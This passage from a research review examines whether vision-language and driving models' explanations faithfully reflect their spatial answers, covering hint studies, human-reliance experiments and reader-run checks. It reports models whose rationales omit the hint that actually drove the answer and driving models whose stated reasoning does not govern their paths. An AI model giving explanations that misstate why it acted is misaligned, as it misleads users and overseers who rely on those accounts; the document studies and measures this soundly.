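The model did better with the answer alone than with the whole rationale. The test shows that a rationale can change the model's answer even when its reasons contribute little. Detailed visual reasoning might still have an effect, because the rationales tested were mostly general remarks once the answer was removed.

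Zaman and Srivastava also tested whether models would mention the hint if they had more chances. They generated 128 responses to each question and kept those that followed the hint. If n responses followed it and c of those mentioned it, the chance that a random selection of k responses includes at least one mention is

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k responses from n. For one model, Gemma 3 4B, this chance reached almost 90 percent with 16 responses when the hint was a professor's opinion. Zaman and Srivastava take this as evidence that many of the rationales were incomplete and not unfaithful. For hints hidden in metadata or given as black squares beside an option, extra responses made little difference.

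A model can score high on this measure even if most of its rationales leave out the hint. If 10 of 100 responses mention the hint, a random selection of 16 of them has about an 84 percent chance of including at least one that does. But a user normally sees only one response, which would leave out the hint nine times in ten.

Barez and colleagues' standard, described in the first section, requires a faithful rationale to disclose every critical cause, so leaving out a decisive hint is a fault. How much the omission matters to a reader depends on whether the stated reasons support the answer without the hint. For example, knowing the answer to a mathematical problem can help a model find a valid solution. Marioriyad and colleagues did not grade the steps, so some of GPT-4o's gains from hints it did not mention may have come with sound reasoning.

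A statement such as "the pillow looks closer" is different, because the reader may take it as an independent observation. If the model said this only because of the hint, the statement adds no evidence beyond the hint itself.

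## How far people can trust an explanation of a spatial answer

Someone who asks a model which object is closer usually sees one answer and one explanation, and has no answer key to check them against. The harm a wrong explanation causes depends on what the person uses it for. Several research groups have measured how explanations affect people's decisions, mostly on factual or moral questions rather than spatial ones.

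### Whether explanations help people spot wrong answers

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people eight difficult questions with two possible answers, such as whether the lungs or the skin contain a higher percentage of water. Each came with an answer from a fictional AI system called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong, but the participants did not know this. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

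| Shown with Theta's answer | People who agreed when it was right | People who agreed when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people more likely to accept both right and wrong answers. People often accepted wrong answers even without explanations, because the researchers had chosen questions that most people get wrong. Averaged over Theta's right and wrong answers, participants were right 44.5 percent of the time with the answer alone, 47.7 percent with an explanation and 52.6 percent with links. The links gave people something to check outside the answer, although 189 of the 308 participants never opened one.

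People were more careful when an explanation contradicted itself, as three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers did. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7 percent of the wrong answers that came with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3 percent of those with consistent ones. Some of the difference may also be due to the three questions themselves, since the researchers did not add the contradictions deliberately.

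None of the right answers in the study came with a contradictory explanation, so the study does not show how people would react to a case like the lamp and the pillow. If they became equally cautious, they would reject some right answers.

In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) showed each of 800 people a picture and a description of a situation, along with a model's moral judgment and its reasoning. The reasoning was either sound or had one planted fault. Participants said whether they saw an error, then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with the judgment and how much they trusted the model.

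| Reasoning | People who reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Missing step | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

People who missed a planted fault gave an average trust rating of 3.12, close to the rating for sound reasoning, while those who reported an error gave 1.99. Noticing the error may not have caused the lower trust, because people who already disagreed with the judgment may have looked harder for mistakes. Confident wording lowered the share who reported an error from 47.0 to 40.5 percent but left trust unchanged.

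Missing steps were the hardest fault to notice and also the most common in ordinary model reasoning. A judge model found them in roughly 56 to 68 percent of chains. The earlier example "The ball is west of him, so it is on his right" is missing a step. Readers may find an axis error even harder to notice, since they have to work out the rotation themselves. Park and colleagues asked people directly about errors, which probably made them look more carefully than they usually would.

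Explanations may add little once people have seen the answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered after seeing an AI's prediction and again after seeing an explanation. When the prediction was wrong, participants' accuracy was 33.67 percent both before and after the explanation. When the prediction was right, their accuracy fell from 64.81 to 62.04 percent. The estimates are too imprecise to rule out a modest effect either way.

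### When the reader cannot see the image

Blind people often use vision-language models to find out what is in a photograph, and they cannot check the explanation by looking. *Believing without Seeing* (He, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2025) introduces two scores to help in such cases. One measures whether the explanation's claims about the image are true, and the other measures whether those claims support the chosen answer over other possible answers.

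In one example, a model is asked what time of day a photograph shows. The right answer is "afternoon", but the model answers "noon", citing a clock and shadows that supposedly show the sun at its highest. The explanation doesn't give the time on the clock. A second model turns the explanation into questions about the image and confirms half of the details, which gives a score of 0.50.

For the other score, the method hides the answer options wherever they appear in the explanation, then estimates how strongly the remaining text supports each option. The estimates are 0.98 for noon, 0.72 for afternoon and almost nothing for the others, so the score is about

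0.98 / (0.98 + 0.72 + 0.01) ≈ 0.57.

Multiplying the two scores gives about 0.29, a warning that the explanation is weak.

He and colleagues then asked people to judge whether a model's answers were right without seeing the images. Each version of the test had 30 participants and 300 judgments per set of questions. On everyday questions from the A-OKVQA benchmark, showing people the combined score with the explanation raised their accuracy by 11.1 percentage points over showing the explanation alone. It also reduced the rate at which they accepted wrong answers by 15.4 points and the rate at which they rejected right ones by 5.3 points. These figures exclude "unsure" responses. The researchers left testing with blind users to later work.

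The scores might work less well for left-right questions. If the explanation is "The ball is to the left of the man", hiding the options "left" and "right" removes the only useful claim, and the rest supports both answers equally. A score for true claims would still help, but a right answer with an ungrounded explanation would score low, and a reader might reject the answer.

### Accepting, learning and predicting

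People use explanations for at least three purposes: to decide whether to accept an answer, to learn how to solve similar problems, and to predict what the model will say next. The same wrong justification can be harmless for one purpose and damaging for the others.

Suppose a delivery robot is driving north along a corridor, and the plan of the building has north at the top. The kitchen is to the east. A model outputs the correct answer, that the robot should turn right, with the explanation that the kitchen is on the right side of the plan. This explanation uses the plan's frame instead of the robot's. The two frames give the same direction here only because the robot is driving towards the top of the plan.

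Someone who only wants to send a robot to the kitchen can use a correct answer even if its explanation is wrong. The only risk is that they notice the mistake and reject a correct instruction.

Later, the robot drives back south along the corridor. The kitchen is still on the right-hand side of the plan, but the robot now has to turn left to reach it. A person who learned the rule from the explanation will send it the wrong way.

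The explanation can also mislead someone trying to predict the model's next answer. If the model actually used the robot's heading the first time, it will probably say "left" this time, while the explanation suggests "right". If it used the plan, the explanation correctly predicts its mistake. Predicting the model therefore requires a faithful explanation, even if the reasoning it describes is wrong, whereas a learner needs a sound one.

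Some experimental evidence suggests that wrong explanations harm learning. *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* (Baer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a study by Spitzer and colleagues in which people classified buildings by architectural style with an AI's help. Incorrect explanations made them worse at the task, both with the AI and when they later worked alone. *Ceci n'est pas une explication* (Knight and Kennedy, 2026) argues that flawed feedback from language-learning tools can reinforce misconceptions because learners, and even teachers, may not notice the flaws. The paper does not test this with an experiment.

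In their own experiment, Baer and colleagues tested how well people could predict an AI's choices. They showed 200 people graphs that a simulated AI had sorted into two classes, with highlighting meant to show which part of each graph the AI had used. The highlighting overlapped with the true part by 100, 85, 70 or 55 percent, depending on the group. After 20 practice graphs with feedback, participants predicted the AI's choice for 20 more.

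Participants predicted the AI's choices less accurately when the highlighting had 70 or 55 percent overlap than when it had full overlap. The comparison between 85 and 100 percent was inconclusive. Even perfect highlighting helped only some people predict well. Some participants predicted the choices accurately but described the wrong pattern when asked what the AI was using, so people can also give right answers with wrong justifications.

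Explanations in words can also help predict a model's answers. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, showed people a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and asked how GPT-4 would answer a related question. For example, the first question might be whether a cheetah could outrun a car, and the second whether it could outrun a sports car. People predicted better when they saw GPT-4's explanation. Judge models did too, with accuracy rising by about 30 percentage points for a weaker judge and 15 for a stronger one. Explanations written after the answer helped about as much as chains of thought.

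*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) also found that explanations helped predict the behaviour of every model it tested. But *Would this change your answer?* (2026), which studied unusual behaviour and mistakes, found no benefit from the ordinary explanations of two Qwen models. After training to explain themselves better, the models gave explanations that helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they contained specific, confident claims that were often wrong.

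These results may conflict because the studies tested different kinds of behaviour. A sensible explanation helps people predict what a model will do when the model behaves sensibly, but it helps less when the model does something odd, such as using the plan's frame instead of the robot's for a robot's turn. This is still a guess, because none of these prediction studies tested spatial questions.

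### Cars that explain their moves

Driving models take camera images and produce both written reasoning and a planned path, so a spatial explanation can be compared with a movement. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes reasoning that improves a robot's performance from reasoning that reflects how it made its decision. Suppose a car changes lanes and its written reasoning cites a fallen tree. If the tree is the real reason, the car should stay in its lane when the tree is not there.

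Researchers compared two versions of the driving model Alpamayo, one of which had extra training by reinforcement learning. An annotator judged whether each version's reasoning matched the scene in 200 samples. The extra training made the planned paths more accurate most reliably when it also improved the reasoning. But the paths often became more accurate even when the reasoning was no better or worse, so more accurate paths were not a dependable sign of better explanations.

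Foutter and colleagues then trained their own planner with rewards from a judge model that checks five links:

- from the scene to the description of it
- from the description to the reason for the move
- from the reason to the chosen manoeuvre
- from the manoeuvre to the path
- directly from the reason to the path

On driving scenes from Germany, 61.4 percent of the planner's outputs passed all five checks, compared with 43.4 percent after training for accurate paths alone, but its paths were about 4 percent less accurate. The checks can detect ungrounded, invalid and inconsistent reasoning. Like the consistency rewards described earlier, they cannot show that the reasoning caused the path, as the researchers acknowledge.

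The researchers also added hazards such as fires and falling cyclists to 66 scenes. In one case, a planner trained only for accurate paths produced reasoning that favored slowing down but a path that sped up. The new planner's reasoning and path both responded properly to the hazard in 7.6 percent of scenes, compared with 4.6 percent for Alpamayo-1.5. That is about five scenes instead of three, which the researchers describe as a 1.6-fold improvement.

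A more direct test is to edit the reasoning and see whether the path changes. Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) tested four driving models this way in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*. In one edit, they changed "nudge left" because of a truck on the right to "nudge right" because of a truck on the left. They subtracted the effect of harmless rewording and compared the remaining effect with that of blanking the cameras.

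They also checked whether the unedited path went to the side that the reasoning said it would. The two tests gave opposite impressions of two of the models:

| Model | Path went to the stated side | Effect of rewriting the decision | Effect of deleting the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 187 of 202 scenes (93%) | 8% | 19% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 71 of 155 scenes (46%) | 19% | Less than 1% |

The last two columns give the change in the path as a share of the change from blanking the cameras. The models drove in different sets of scenes. AutoVLA's path usually matched its stated direction, but that direction was not the main cause of the path, since changing the text had less effect than deleting it. The content of the reasoning had more effect on Alpamayo-1.5's path, but its stated direction predicted where the car would end up no better than a coin toss.

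The 46 percent figure may partly reflect a difference in frames. "Nudge left" normally means left within the lane, while Manalu and colleagues looked at which side the path ended on. A car could nudge left in a lane that bends right and still finish to the right of where it was initially pointing. It could also return to the middle of the lane before the path ends. Measuring the movement relative to the lane would show how much this difference matters.

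The reasoning did respond to the scene. When the researchers removed an object that a model had cited as a reason, such as a parked truck, the new reasoning no longer mentioned it. But the new path did not always follow the new plan. *CausalDriveBench* (2026) similarly found no correlation across models between reasoning in words and driving behaviour, so a model that explains driving situations well may not drive accordingly.

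### Checks a reader can run

A reader with access to the model can test a spatial answer by changing the question or the image. In the earlier floor plan, the man is at (0, 4) facing the camera, and the ball is at (1, 4), on his left. The table shows what should happen to a sound answer under five checks.

| Check | Expected result | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Mirror the photograph | The ball is now on the man's right | Two errors that cancel |
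| Swap the objects, using the camera's frame | "The ball is right of the man" becomes "the man is left of the ball" | A mistake about which way he faces |
| Ask from both viewpoints | The ball is on the camera's right and the man's left | Which viewpoint the model used originally |
| Ask for coordinates and axes | The ball is 1 m to the camera's right of the man, who faces the camera | Invented measurements |
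| Locate the objects with a separate tool | The ball is further right in the picture | Which way the man faces |

Each check works best in a new conversation because, in Zhang's experiments, small open models tended to follow a rationale they had already written, even after the image changed. Comparing the explanations as well as the answers also helps. If the answer changes after mirroring but the explanation still puts the ball on the right of the picture, the explanation is ungrounded.

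Mirroring and swapping show whether the answer depends on the arrangement of the objects, but not whether the model reads that arrangement correctly. *Decodable Is Not Grounded* (2026) describes a model that used a real depth cue with the wrong sign. It scored below chance with the image and did better with a plain grey one. Such a model could change its answer whenever the objects changed places and still be wrong every time. A question with a known answer would help expose this.

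Swapping also requires care with frames. In the camera's frame, if the ball is right of the man, then the man must be left of the ball. The direction need not reverse when the questions use each object's own left and right. Suppose the man faces the camera and a woman stands beside him, on the camera's right, with her back to the camera. She is on his left and he is on her left, so a model that answers "left" to both questions is correct.

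If the model gets a follow-up question from the man's viewpoint wrong, it has trouble with that viewpoint, but its original answer may still have been sound if it needed only the camera's view. If the model gets the follow-up right, it may still have used a different method the first time.

Coordinates let the reader do the last step of the reasoning. Let the man's facing direction be (a, b), where a is the part towards the camera's right and b is the part away from the camera. If the ball is dx to the camera's right of the man and dz further from the camera than he is, then

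- distance in front of him = a·dx + b·dz
- distance to his right = b·dx − a·dz

When the man faces the camera, (a, b) is (0, −1) and the distance to his right is −1, as in the earlier calculation. If he turns to face the camera's right, (a, b) becomes (1, 0). A ball at (1, 3) has dx = 1 and dz = −1, so it is then 1 m in front of him and 1 m to his right. A model that gives these coordinates but says the ball is on his left has made an invalid step.

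The coordinates themselves may be wrong, or even made up, as ViGoRL-Spatial's were for the grey image with the cave. The options in the question can also affect the answer. *Sophon* (2026) asked models to name the axis along which something had moved. When the options included clockwise and counter-clockwise rotation as well as the two axes, accuracy fell towards the one-in-six level expected from guessing, even for GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.6. A reader who asks only "x or y?" may therefore get the right axis from a model that would call the same movement a rotation if rotation were an option.

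A separate tool can check a spatial answer without relying on the model's own measurements. In *Predicting When to Trust Vision-Language Models for Spatial Reasoning*, Imran and Lee (2026) checked claims by two older models using an object detector, which drew a box around each object, and a program that compared the centres of the boxes. For one model, this comparison scored 0.493 at telling right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Combining it with the overlap of the boxes, the detector's confidence and the model's own confidence raised the score to 0.674.

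The poor result may be partly because the program allows only one direction for each pair. If a lamp is 100 pixels to the left of a chair and 150 pixels above it, the program labels it "above" and treats the true claim "left" as a contradiction. A reader can avoid this by checking the horizontal and vertical positions separately. Even then, the boxes can be used to check positions in the picture, but not depth or the man's own left and right.

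### What explanations add

Asking the model to look again is the simplest check, but it is unreliable. Yang and colleagues asked three open models to reconsider their own reasoning, without telling them where any mistake was. On RealWorldQA, accuracy rose for InternVL3.5-8B but fell for Qwen3-VL-8B and Llama-3.2-11B.

The models did better with outside evidence. Yang and colleagues used a detector and a depth estimator to find the earliest claim that the image reliably contradicted, then gave the model the evidence and had it revise its reasoning from that claim onward. Averaged over five benchmarks, accuracy rose from 64.3 to 70.6 percent for Qwen, from 56.1 to 68.6 percent for InternVL and from 63.6 to 67.7 percent for Llama.

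In a sample of 200 RealWorldQA questions, the share of spatial claims that people judged true rose from 82 to 92 percent, and accuracy rose from 45 to 57 percent. Some of the improvement may have come from the extra measurements rather than from corrected reasoning, but the written claims gave the tools something specific to check.

This is a good argument for having models explain spatial answers. Grounded chains are right more often than ungrounded ones, as Yang and colleagues also found, so checking a chain's claims gives a reader some evidence about whether the answer is right. The explanation can also point to the evidence for the answer. In *Towards Self-Explainable Document Visual Question Answering with Chain-of-Explanation Predictions* (2026), a model marked the part of a document that contained its answer. The marks helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, and people could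 often find the right answer from the marks alone. A box around each object could help a sighted reader check a claim about left and right, though it would not show whose left the claim referred to.

Some of the newest models Zhang tested also tend to follow the image over their own earlier text, so a false sentence is less likely to lead to a wrong answer. But unless the model corrects the sentence, the reader will see a right answer after a wrong explanation.
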